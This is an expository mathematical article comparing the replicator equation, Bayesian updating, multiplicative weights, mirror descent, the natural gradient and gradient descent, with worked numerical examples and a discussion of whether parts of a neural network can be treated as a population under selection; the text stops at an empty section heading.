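# Formal equivalences between replicator dynamics, Bayesian updating and gradient-based learning

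## Selection, belief and training written as update rules

An update rule is a formula that takes a system's current state and returns its next one. Biologists describe natural selection with one such rule, the replicator equation, which gives the make-up of a population after each generation. Statisticians use Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities of competing hypotheses in light of new data. Engineers train neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, by gradient descent, which changes a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. These rules were developed in separate fields, but they are closely related mathematically, and some of the relations are exact.

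Such relations are useful because they let results from one field be applied in another. If one equation governs both gene variants and hypotheses, a theorem about gene variants also applies to hypotheses. The hard part is translating between fields, especially deciding what corresponds to gene variants outside biology.

### The replicator equation

Take a population that contains several types, say several variants of one gene. A type's *share* (biologists usually say frequency) is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, so the shares always add up to one. Its *fitness* is the factor by which it multiplies in a generation. To get a type's new share, multiply its old share by its fitness and divide by the mean fitness of the whole population. With $x_i$ for the share of type $i$, $f_i$ for its fitness and a prime for the next generation,

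$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j .$$

Suppose types A, B and C start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and have fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4. The mean fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9, and the new shares are about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. B's share grows slightly because its fitness is just above the mean. One generation later, its share drops to about 0.24, although its fitness is still 2, because the spread of C has raised the mean to about 2.6. Only fitness relative to the mean affects the shares, so doubling every fitness would leave them the same.

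Mathematicians call the set of all possible lists of shares the *simplex*. For two types it is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle whose corners represent populations of a single type. Selection moves a point within this triangle. A point on an edge, where one type is absent, stays on that edge because zero times any fitness is zero. The equation therefore needs an extra term to represent mutation, and its users must list all the types at the start.

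Fitness was constant in the example, but it often varies with the shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the classic case, R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. When females outnumber males, a male has more expected grandchildren than a female, so males have higher fitness. The reverse holds when males outnumber females. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent fitness* and write $f_i(x)$ in place of $f_i$, where $x$ is the list of all shares.

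There is also a continuous version, for shares that change smoothly in time. The rate of change of a share equals the share multiplied by the gap between the type's fitness and the mean:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,\bigl(f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\bigr).$$

In this version, fitness is a growth rate, which may be negative, and adding the same amount to every type's fitness has no effect. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, credit the equation to a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker, though it had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. They add that shares can vary smoothly only if the population is infinitely large or each $x_i$ is an expected value over many populations. In a finite population, chance also changes the shares.

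### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule applies to a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, its *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. To get the new probability, the *posterior*, multiply the prior by the likelihood and divide by the overall probability of the data. With $H_i$ for the hypotheses and $E$ for the evidence,

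$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(E) = \sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j).$$

A bag holds three kinds of coin. Half of the coins land heads with probability 0.25, 30% with probability 0.5, and 20% with probability 1. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and gets heads. The overall probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.475, so the posteriors for the three kinds are about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. These match the shares in the gene example, and *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2010) sets out the term-by-term correspondence that explains why. After each toss, the posteriors become the priors for the next toss of the same coin.

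In the bag-of-coins example, hypotheses and their probabilities replace types and their shares. Nothing reproduces, and the coin in the person's hand stays the same kind throughout while the degrees of belief change. Likelihoods, like fitnesses, need not add up to one, and in this example they add up to 1.75.

### Gradient descent on a loss

A neural network is a function made of simple connected units called neurons, usually thousands to billions of them (Erden, 2025, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*). A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant (the *bias*), and applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero. The weights and biases are the network's *parameters*, and training is the search for good values for them. Once the parameters are fixed, the network turns each input into a definite output.

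That search needs a score. The *loss* is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, on average over the training examples, and lower is better. Designers choose it to suit the task; in the words of University of Cambridge lecture notes, "we're free to invent whatever we think is useful". The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter rises and all the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its own slope:

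$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the step size. As the step size approaches zero, the rule becomes *gradient flow*, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and many variants add momentum or give each parameter its own step size.

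A network with two weights illustrates the rule. Its output is $w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2$, its loss is the squared error, and its single training example has inputs $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 2$ and a correct output of −1. If both weights start at 1, the output is 3 and the loss is 16. The slopes of the loss with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 8 and 16, so a step with $\eta$ = 0.075 changes the weights to 0.4 and −0.2. The output is then 0 and the loss is 1.

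The weights added up to 2 before the step and 0.2 after it, and one of them is now negative, whereas shares always add up to 1 and are never negative. The step also changes the weights by subtraction, so a weight of exactly zero can change at the next step, but selection and Bayes' rule multiply, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

| | Replicator equation | Bayes' rule | Gradient descent |
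|---|---|---|---|
| State | Shares of types | Probabilities of hypotheses | One list of parameters |
| Limits on the state | No negative entries; total of one | No negative entries; total of one | None in general |
| Source of change | Fitness | Likelihood | Slope of the loss |
| Operation | Multiply, then rescale | Multiply, then rescale | Subtract |
| Competing types | Gene variants, strategies | Hypotheses | None in the rule itself |

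Most of the difficulties arise in the last row, because gradient descent adjusts a single network. A theorist has to introduce a population, either by imagining many networks side by side or by dividing the single network into parts.

### What counts as a part of a network

A *network part* can be a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, a path, or a larger subnetwork. An attention head is a unit of a language model that determines, for each word, which earlier words to draw information from. A path is a chain of connections from input to output. Researchers often use *circuit* for a group of parts that together carry out one recognisable computation.

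Engineers chose some of these divisions when they designed the network, but a trained network's computation may not follow them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer what networks have learned, and much of the field's recent work has been a search for better parts to divide them into. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated features, and that some representations in language models may span several layers. The paper concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers.

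In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division. Their method learns to split this vector into pieces that sum to the original parameters, with only a few pieces needed for any given input. In a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. A theorist who treated heads as the competing types in that model would therefore list different types from one who used the learned pieces, and the training rule gives no reason to prefer either list.

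Applying the replicator equation to neurons also requires defining each neuron's share. Biologists calculate a gene variant's share by counting its copies, but a particular neuron occurs only once in its network. A researcher would have to define its share another way, perhaps by the size of its weights or its effect on the output, and then show that training changes that share as the replicator equation requires.

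### Three senses of "equivalent"

Writers on these subjects use "equivalent" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is *exact identity*, where the two equations agree term by term once the symbols are renamed. From the same starting point, they produce the same numbers at every step, as in the gene and coin examples above. Every theorem about one equation then holds for the other under the same conditions.

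Two processes can follow the same equation and still differ in kind. If money is held in several savings accounts with different fixed interest rates, each account's share of the total follows the discrete replicator equation exactly, though no account has offspring. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) makes the same point about belief, noting that the equation describes any proportional growth followed by rescaling and that many such systems perform no inference. The identity therefore transfers only what follows from the equation, not what biologists know about populations from other sources.

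*Agreement in a limit* is weaker. Two rules may differ at every finite step and still come together as the steps shrink, or they may match to first order, which means that the difference between them is of the order of the step size squared. The two versions of the replicator equation stand in this relation. Write the fitness of each type in the discrete version as $1 + \varepsilon r_i$, where $r_i$ is a growth rate and $\varepsilon$ is small. One generation then changes the share by

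$$x_i' - x_i = \frac{\varepsilon\, x_i (r_i - \bar r)}{1 + \varepsilon \bar r},$$

and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks the denominator approaches one, which leaves $\varepsilon$ times the continuous rate of change.

Small differences can add up over many steps, however. In a population that plays rock-scissors-paper, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, the continuous equation moves the shares in a closed loop around the even mixture of the three strategies. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that under the discrete equation the shares drift away from the even mixture. They add that dominated strategies, which do worse than some rival whatever the others play, can survive in discrete time. A larger background payoff for every type makes each step smaller and reduces these departures from the continuous equation. So a conclusion about long-run behaviour proved in a limit holds for a real process with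 finite steps only if the steps are small enough, and showing how small they must be requires a separate argument.

The weakest claim is that the processes share a notation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection, Bayesian updating and most training algorithms in the single form $\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$. The term $f$ is a force towards better performance, $M$ rescales it, $b$ collects momentum and similar effects, and $\xi$ is noise. In natural selection, $M$ describes how traits vary together across a population. In Newton's method, an optimisation technique, $M$ is the inverse curvature of the performance function at one point, and there is no population. Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Common notation makes algorithms easier to compare and sometimes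 points to a real theorem, but it is not enough to carry results about one process over to another, because two processes can fit the same template and behave quite differently.

### The question about network parts

Several writers already treat the parts of a single network as a population. *Pruning as Evolution* (Shah and Khan, 2026) models neurons, heads and filters (the pattern detectors of image networks) as populations under selection. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues) likens the different solutions inside an untrained network to species competing for limited resources. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* starts from the discrete replicator equation and develops a theory of how replicators form coalitions. Its author wants the theory "to apply to circuits in Claude", Anthropic's language model. Such work draws on some of the best-known conclusions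 of evolutionary biology, for instance that a "selfish" gene can spread while harming the organism that carries it. If the same held for circuits, training could strengthen parts of a network that harm the network as a whole.

Whether the replicator equation applies to the parts of a network depends on what the types are. In different results, they may be hypotheses, possible answers to a question, or whole networks. A proof about a population of whole networks does not describe the parts inside any one of them. To apply the equation to parts, a writer has to name them, say which number is the share of each, and show that ordinary training changes each share in proportion to that share times the part's fitness advantage. The analogy with selfish genes also requires each part to have its own fitness, which can rise while the whole network's falls, but gradient descent uses the same loss for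 every part.

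## Bayes' rule and the replicator equation: an exact identity and its limits

Shalizi (2009) and Harper independently published the full correspondence between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation at about the same time. A type's current share of the population corresponds to a hypothesis's prior probability, its fitness to the likelihood, its new share to the posterior, and the population's mean fitness to the overall probability of the data. Shalizi gave the correspondence in an appendix to a statistics paper, *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper used it as the starting point of a paper on evolutionary games.

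In the blog post *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace*, Shalizi (2009) recalls that he came to the idea through a seminar on classifiers. He was puzzled by a method that averages many models and cuts each model's weight exponentially with its number of errors. He realised that a very large genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions according to their fitness, would do the same if it had no mutation or crossover. The next day he saw that Bayes' rule also fits this description, with the likelihood taking the place of the error count.

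### One coin, three strains

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and each hypothesis has a prior of one third. Suppose also that a dish holds 100 cells of each of three bacterial strains, and that a dose of a drug leaves 20% of the first strain alive, 50% of the second and 80% of the third. The table tracks the hypotheses through two tosses that land heads and the strains through two doses.

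| Chance of heads, or fitness | Prior | After one head | After two heads | Cells at start | After one dose | After two doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 150 | 93 |

The hardiest strain makes up 64 of the last 93 cells, or 0.69, which is also the posterior probability of the third hypothesis. The surviving fraction of the original 300 cells is 0.31, which is also the probability of two heads in a row under the prior. It equals the product of mean fitness at the first dose (0.5) and at the second (0.62). Statisticians call this product the marginal likelihood and use it to compare whole models. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, suggests that biologists could use it to test rival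 accounts of mutation.

If the third toss gives tails, the likelihoods become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the posteriors change to 0.11, 0.44 and 0.45. In the dish, this corresponds to switching to a drug that kills most of the strain that had been gaining share. Shalizi therefore describes Bayesian updating as natural selection, without variation, in a fluctuating environment.

### Fitnesses that cannot be likelihoods

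Every use of Bayes' rule is a case of the replicator equation, but the reverse does not hold. The hypothesis that a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads gives heads that probability however likely the other hypotheses are. Fitness, however, can depend on population shares, as in Fisher's account of the sex ratio, where a male's fitness depends on how many other males there are. Harper and Shalizi both conclude that Bayes' rule is the special case in which fitness does not depend on the shares. Akyıldız keeps the two formulas identical by allowing a likelihood that depends on the whole previous distribution. The algebra is correct, but this "likelihood" is no longer the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data, so theorems about Bayesian inference that rely on that meaning no longer apply. For example, two heads and a tail lead to the same posterior in any order because the likelihoods multiply,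 but with share-dependent fitness the order of events can change the result.

The second restriction is that a hypothesis's probabilities for all the possible outcomes must add up to one. If it gives heads 0.8, it must give tails 0.2, so a hypothesis that gives one outcome a higher probability than a rival does must give another outcome a lower one. Fitnesses are not constrained in this way, and one strain of bacteria may survive better than another under every drug. This makes no difference in a single generation, because dividing all the fitnesses by the same number turns them into possible probabilities. Across a full list of drugs, however, rescaling may not be enough. Even if the fitnesses under each drug are rescaled by a separate factor, which leaves selection unchanged, a strain that is fitter under every drug will still have a larger total across the drugs, so the strains' totals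 cannot all equal one.

Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, prove a version of this for two-player games. They use the continuous replicator equation, in which a strategy's fitness is its expected payoff against the opponent's current mixture of moves. Fitness in that equation adds to the logarithm of a strategy's share, so a payoff must act as a log probability. Each strategy's payoffs must therefore be the logs of a probability distribution over the opponent's moves, after adding constants that do not affect the dynamics. For a player with two strategies, this is possible if and only if neither weakly dominates the other (a strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every move and better against at least one). With more strategies, the absence of dominance is not enough, and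 the Bayesian interpretation fails in almost every game where a player has more strategies than the opponent.

Defection is the dominant strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. Defection does better against any opponent, and it takes over under the usual replicator equation.

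Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then replace expected payoff with a score that has a Bayesian reading in every game. With $A_{ik}$ for the payoff of strategy $i$ against move $k$, and $y_k$ for the probability of that move, the score is

$$f_i = \sum_k A_{ik} \ln y_k .$$

This treats payoffs as counts. Strategy $i$ becomes the hypothesis that the opponent will make move $k$ exactly $A_{ik}$ times, and its score is the log probability of those moves. Against the same opponent, cooperation now scores 3 ln 0.5, about −2.1, and defection scores 6 ln 0.5, about −4.2. Larger payoffs always lower the score because the log of a probability below one is negative. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a strictly dominant strategy dies out from any starting point where every strategy is present. Both players therefore end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defecting in the Harmony game, where cooperation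 is dominant and best for everyone.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on reading payoffs as counts, which turns a high payoff into a prediction that is hard to meet. The score also omits a combinatorial factor from the full probability of a set of counts. With that factor restored, cooperation stays ahead at the payoffs above, but first adding 20 to every payoff puts defection ahead in some states, although a uniform increase should not matter. The model describes one agent planning against an imagined opponent, with no noise and no discounting of old evidence. The paper does not recommend the Bayesian version over the ordinary one, and it leaves open whether any multi-agent learning algorithm follows the Bayesian version.

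### Does selection always approach a stable state?

Harper used the dictionary to bring a measure from information theory into evolutionary games. Call a state $\hat x$ *evolutionarily stable* if, whenever the population is in some other state $x$ nearby, a small group with the mixture $\hat x$ would have higher average fitness than the population does. In symbols, $\hat x \cdot f(x) > x \cdot f(x)$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. An even sex ratio is an example, since whichever sex is rarer has the advantage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the population is from this state:

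$$D(\hat x \,\|\, x) = \sum_i \hat x_i \ln \frac{\hat x_i}{x_i}.$$

It is zero when the two lists of shares agree and positive otherwise. Harper's theorem concerns an *interior* stable state, one in which every type is present. Under the continuous replicator equation, the divergence from such a state falls all along the path, as long as the population starts close enough. The proof takes one line, because only the $x_i$ change with time:

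$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\sum_i \hat x_i\,\frac{1}{x_i}\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\sum_i \hat x_i\,(f_i - \bar f) = -\bigl(\hat x \cdot f - x \cdot f\bigr) < 0 .$$

The last step is the definition of stability. Each step also holds in reverse, so a state is stable exactly when the divergence from it falls.

In a second theorem, Harper claims the same for the discrete equation, the one that matches Bayes' rule, but only half of the theorem is true. Over one generation the divergence changes by $-\sum_i \hat x_i \ln (f_i/\bar f)$. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so this change is at least $-\ln(\hat x \cdot f/\bar f)$, but Harper's proof has "at most". With the inequality corrected, a divergence that falls in every generation implies that the state is stable, but the converse does not hold.

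For a counterexample, take two types, each with fitness $e^{-6x_i}$, so that the rarer type always has the advantage and the even mixture is evolutionarily stable. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.31 and 0.69 in the next generation, then 0.81 and 0.19. The population overshoots the even mixture by more each time, and the divergence rises from 0.02 to 0.08 and then to 0.25. If the 6 in the exponent is replaced by 3, the divergence falls in every generation. The theorem holds for the continuous equation and for sufficiently weak selection, but it can fail in discrete generations when selection is strong.

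Ordinary Bayesian updating lies outside both versions in any case. Likelihoods do not depend on the shares, and when fitness is fixed no interior state can be stable, because a mixture with more of the fittest type always does better. The state to aim for is certainty in the true hypothesis, and the divergence from it is minus the log of that hypothesis's probability. This can rise. In the coin example, the tail on the third toss cut the probability of the 0.8 hypothesis from 0.69 to 0.45 and so raised the divergence from 0.37 to 0.80. If that hypothesis is true, however, the divergence falls on average. Write $P(k \mid H^*)$ for the probability of outcome $k$ under the true hypothesis and $P(k)$ for its overall probability. The expected change at the next toss is

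$$\sum_k P(k \mid H^*) \ln \frac{P(k)}{P(k \mid H^*)},$$

which is minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence and so is never positive.

### When every hypothesis is false

In practice, the true value is often not among the candidates. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.6, but the candidates are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the data favour 0.5 over 0.8 by about 4,700 to 1, although both are wrong.

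The 0.5 hypothesis does better in the long run even though the 0.8 hypothesis has the higher average fitness, or likelihood per toss (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, against 0.5). Likelihoods multiply from toss to toss, so long-run success depends on the average of their logarithms, which is about −0.78 for the 0.8 hypothesis and −0.69 for the 0.5 hypothesis. The same holds for strains in a changing environment, where one very bad season can cancel several good ones.

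Shalizi proved a general version that covers infinitely many hypotheses and data in which each observation may depend on all the earlier ones. His main assumption is that each hypothesis's log-likelihood per observation settles down to a limit. Write $h(\theta)$ for the rate at which hypothesis $\theta$ falls behind the true process, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation, and $h_{\min}$ for the lowest such rate available. Under further conditions, the posterior density at $\theta$ shrinks roughly as

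$$e^{-t\,(h(\theta) - h_{\min})}$$

after $t$ observations, and the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The gap between the true probabilities and the forecasts made by averaging over the posterior also has a long-run limit, which $h_{\min}$ sets. In biological terms, selection takes the population to the peaks of long-run fitness and reduces its diversity on the way.

The further conditions matter because some hypotheses fit the data well for a while and then fail. Shalizi's blog post describes a model that has memorised the first 13,127 observations and predicts that they will repeat forever. It fits those data perfectly and then fails, but by then another model has memorised the first 26,254. If the prior gives such models too much weight, the posterior moves from one to the next and never concentrates on a useful model. The theorems therefore require the prior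 weight on badly behaved hypotheses to be exponentially small. How small depends on the process that generates the data, so nobody can check the condition from the prior alone.

Even when the conditions hold, the posterior may not converge on any single hypothesis. One of Shalizi's examples is a random string of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of recent symbols and never gives any symbol a probability of exactly zero. None is correct, and a longer memory always improves the predictions, so every hypothesis eventually loses its weight to others. The predictions averaged over the posterior still converge on the true probabilities, but the posterior always wrongly implies that the sequence 010 can occur. A population can therefore keep adapting to its environment without any one type taking over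 for good.

Shalizi notes that all but one of the main theorems would also hold for rules that multiply weights according to some measure of error other than the likelihood, provided the accumulated error per observation converges.

### Mutation and finite populations

Because plain updating never adds a hypothesis to the list, Shalizi says that the replicator equation covers the "selective retention" half of Darwin and Wallace's mechanism and leaves out "blind variation". Biologists can add mutation with the *replicator-mutator equation*,

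$$x_i' = \frac{\sum_j x_j f_j K_{ji}}{\bar f},$$

where $K_{ji}$ is the chance that an offspring of type $j$ is of type $i$.

Akyıldız showed that this formula is also standard in statistics, as the prediction step for a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state changes at random between observations. Suppose that after each toss there is a 10% chance that someone secretly swaps the coin for one of the other two kinds. After the first head the probabilities are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and allowing for a swap changes them to 0.16, 0.33 and 0.50. Three strains with a 10% mutation rate would have the same shares. The interpretation differs because mutation makes some offspring a different strain from their parents, while a swap changes which hypothesis about the coin is true.

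Mutation also weakens the influence of old data. Under mild conditions, the influence of past data on estimates of a changing hidden state decays exponentially. Akyıldız therefore argues that evolution under the replicator-mutator equation is closer to tracking the present environment than to learning from the whole record. Even with mutation, the population can contain only the types in the table $K$.

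When traits vary continuously and observations arrive continuously, the match holds only in a limit. In *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, Pathiraja and Wacker (2025) approximate the record of a noisy signal with short straight segments. They prove that, as the segments shrink, the replicator-mutator equation converges to the standard equation for estimating a hidden signal. Fitness is minus half the squared error between the observation and the value predicted from the trait.

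Pathiraja and Wacker also added a share-dependent term, which rewards traits for agreeing with the rest of the population or differing from it. The result is no longer a Bayesian posterior, but it can be useful when the model is wrong. They tested it on a linear system with Gaussian noise, where the assumed dynamics had an unknown bias. Many settings minimised the long-run squared error, but only one also made the reported uncertainty equal to the actual error. In most cases, that setting included the share-dependent term. Whether the advantage extends to nonlinear systems is unknown.

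All of these equations ignore the effects of chance in small populations. The *Wright-Fisher model* of population genetics includes them by keeping the population at a fixed size and having each member of a new generation copy a randomly chosen member of the old one. With selection, the probability of choosing a parent is proportional to its fitness. Statisticians use a similar procedure, the *particle filter*, when an exact posterior is too hard to compute. It holds a fixed number of sample hypotheses, weights each by its likelihood, and draws a new set with probabilities proportional to the weights. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayes and Darwin*, identify the two procedures as equivalent algorithms. *Evaluating Posterior Distributions by Selectively Breeding Prior Samples* (2022) applies this idea by breeding a sample from the prior until it becomes a sample from the posterior.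 Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025), in *From Bayes to Darwin*, build on this idea with a computer model in which selecting groups of units for good inference leads to Darwinian evolution among the units.

A finite population follows Bayes' rule only approximately. After two heads, the exact posterior of the 0.2 hypothesis is 0.04, and ten random draws from that posterior would not include the hypothesis about 64% of the time. Without mutation, a lost hypothesis could not return, whereas under the exact rule a long run of tails would raise its probability again.

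In the Bayesian reading, the competing types are whole hypotheses. Each assigns a probability to all the observed data, and this likelihood serves as its fitness. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is a complete set of parameter values. A single neuron assigns no probability to the training data without the rest of the network, so it has no likelihood to serve as fitness. Noise in gradient descent can make training resemble approximate sampling from a posterior, but even then each sample is an entire network.

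## Multiplicative weights, mirror descent and the natural gradient

Computer scientists arrived at a form of the replicator equation while studying a learner that repeatedly assigns probabilities to several options, such as moves in a game. After each round, the learner finds out how well every option would have done. The *multiplicative weights update* is a standard rule for adjusting the probabilities in response. The options correspond to the competing types, and an option's probability is its share.

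### From a penalty on movement to the replicator equation

Let $x_i$ be the current share of option $i$ and $f_i$ its latest payoff. Moving all the probability to the option that has just paid best would be rash, because payoffs may be noisy or may change. The learner therefore pays a penalty for moving, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new shares $x'$ from the old ones. It picks the $x'$ that maximises

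$$\sum_i x_i' f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i x_i' \ln\frac{x_i'}{x_i},$$

where a larger step size $\eta$ makes movement cheaper. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another cannot help, so the slope of this expression must be the same number $c$ for every option:

$$f_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\Bigl(\ln\frac{x_i'}{x_i} + 1\Bigr) = c .$$

Solving for $x_i'$, and choosing $c$ so that the shares add up to one, gives the multiplicative weights update:

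$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,e^{\eta f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{\eta f_j}} .$$

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, list "exponential weights", "Hedge" and "entropic mirror descent" as other names for it.

The multiplicative weights update is the discrete replicator equation with fitness $e^{\eta f_i}$. The three gene variants with fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4 correspond to options with payoffs of 0, 0.69 and 1.39 (the natural logarithms of the fitnesses) and a step size of 1, and the new shares are again 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. Bayes' rule is the case in which the payoff is the log-likelihood and the step size is 1. The posterior therefore best balances fitting the new data against staying close to the prior, in the sense that it maximizes the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior. The maximum is the logarithm of the overall probability of the data.

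When the step size $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta f_i}$ is close to $1 + \eta f_i$, the form of fitness used earlier to derive the continuous replicator equation from the discrete one. Each share then changes by about $\eta\,x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, so multiplicative weights approaches the continuous replicator equation as $\eta$ shrinks, with payoff in place of fitness. The match with the discrete equation, by contrast, is exact.

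*Mirror descent* applies the same recipe to any function that a learner wants to raise or lower. The slopes of the function at the current point play the part of the payoffs, and the learner may choose how to measure the cost of a step. Allen-Zhu and Orecchia (2016), in *Linear Coupling*, give the usual family of costs, the Bregman divergences. Each comes from a bowl-shaped function $F$ and measures how far $F$ at the new point $y$ lies above the straight-line forecast made from the old point $x$:

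$$F(y) - F(x) - \nabla F(x)\cdot(y - x).$$

If $F$ is half the sum of squares, the penalty for moving is half the squared distance, and mirror descent reduces to ordinary gradient descent. If $F$ is $\sum_i x_i \ln x_i$, the penalty on the simplex is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the result is multiplicative weights. In *Group Entropies and Mirror Duality*, Cichocki and Tempesta (2026) replace the logarithm with a large family of generalised logarithms and get a different update from each. Mirror descent therefore includes many update rules, and the replicator equation is the limit of one of them, multiplicative weights.

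### Steepest ascent on the simplex

The Kullback-Leibler penalty has a simple form for small moves. If the shares change by small amounts $v_i$ that add up to zero, the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{x_i}.$$

The sum is the squared length of the move under the *Fisher information metric*, which statisticians use to measure how easily two similar distributions can be told apart from samples. Population geneticists call it the Shahshahani metric, and Harper's *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) identifies the two as the same metric. Dividing by $x_i$ gives a change in a rare type's share more weight than an equal change in a common type's. With two types, raising a share from 0.010 to 0.011 has about 25 times the squared length of raising it from 0.500 to 0.501.

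Now suppose that the payoffs are the slopes of a single function $U$ of the shares, $f_i = \partial U/\partial x_i$. The steepest way up is the move that gains the most for its length, so one maximises

$$\sum_i v_i f_i - \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{x_i}$$

over moves that add up to zero. Setting the slopes equal gives $v_i = \eta\,x_i(f_i - c)$, and the moves add up to zero only if $c$ is the mean payoff $\bar f$. The direction of steepest ascent is the replicator equation. Steepest ascent under the Fisher metric is called the *natural gradient*, and Harper notes that information geometers already knew the replicator equation by that name.

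Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, give a biological example in which each organism carries two copies of a gene and its fitness depends on the pair. The order of the copies makes no difference, so the table of fitnesses is symmetric, and selection climbs the function $U$, which is half the mean fitness. In many games the payoffs are not the slopes of any function. The replicator equation still applies to these games, but it does not climb a function.

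Harper and Safyan also give the dynamics that ordinary Euclidean distance would produce on the simplex, where each share changes at the rate $f_i$ minus the unweighted average of the payoffs. An absent type with an above-average payoff would then start to grow, and a finite step could push a rare type's share below zero. The Fisher metric prevents both because the length it assigns to a given change in a share grows without bound as the share approaches zero.

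### Fisher's theorem

How fast does $U$ rise along this path? Each share contributes its slope times its rate of change, so

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,x_i\,(f_i - \bar f) = \sum_i x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f),$$

the variance in fitness across the population. Differences in fitness count twice, once because they make the shares change faster and once because they make each change worth more. If all types are equally fit, nothing improves.

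With constant fitnesses, $U$ is the mean fitness, and the formula is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that R. A. Fisher published in 1930. For growth rates of 1, 2 and 4 with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance is 1.29, so mean fitness initially rises at that rate. In the discrete equation, the gain over one generation is the variance divided by the mean, or 0.68, which takes the mean from 1.9 to about 2.6.

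Biologists long disputed what Fisher's theorem means when fitness is not constant. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, writes the change in mean fitness as a sum of two terms. The first comes from changing shares and always equals the variance in fitness. The second comes from changes in the fitnesses themselves and can be positive or negative. In the two-copy gene example, the second term equals the first, so mean fitness rises at twice the variance. In other cases, the second term can be negative and larger in size than the first, so mean fitness falls while selection continues. George Price and others argued that Fisher had meant only the first term, and the biologist Warren Ewens concluded that under this reading the theorem lacked the biological substance Fisher had claimed for it.

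Baez proves a version without this difficulty. The squared speed at which the shares change, measured with the Fisher metric, equals the variance in fitness, whatever the fitnesses depend on. The shares therefore change whenever the variance is positive, but mean fitness may not rise.

Baez points out that the generality of this result is also a drawback. The shares of any positive quantities whose rates of change depend on their current values obey the replicator equation if the fitness of each quantity is defined as its rate of change divided by its size. This would also be true of the weights of a neural network as long as they stayed positive, but we would learn nothing about training from it.

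### Finite steps

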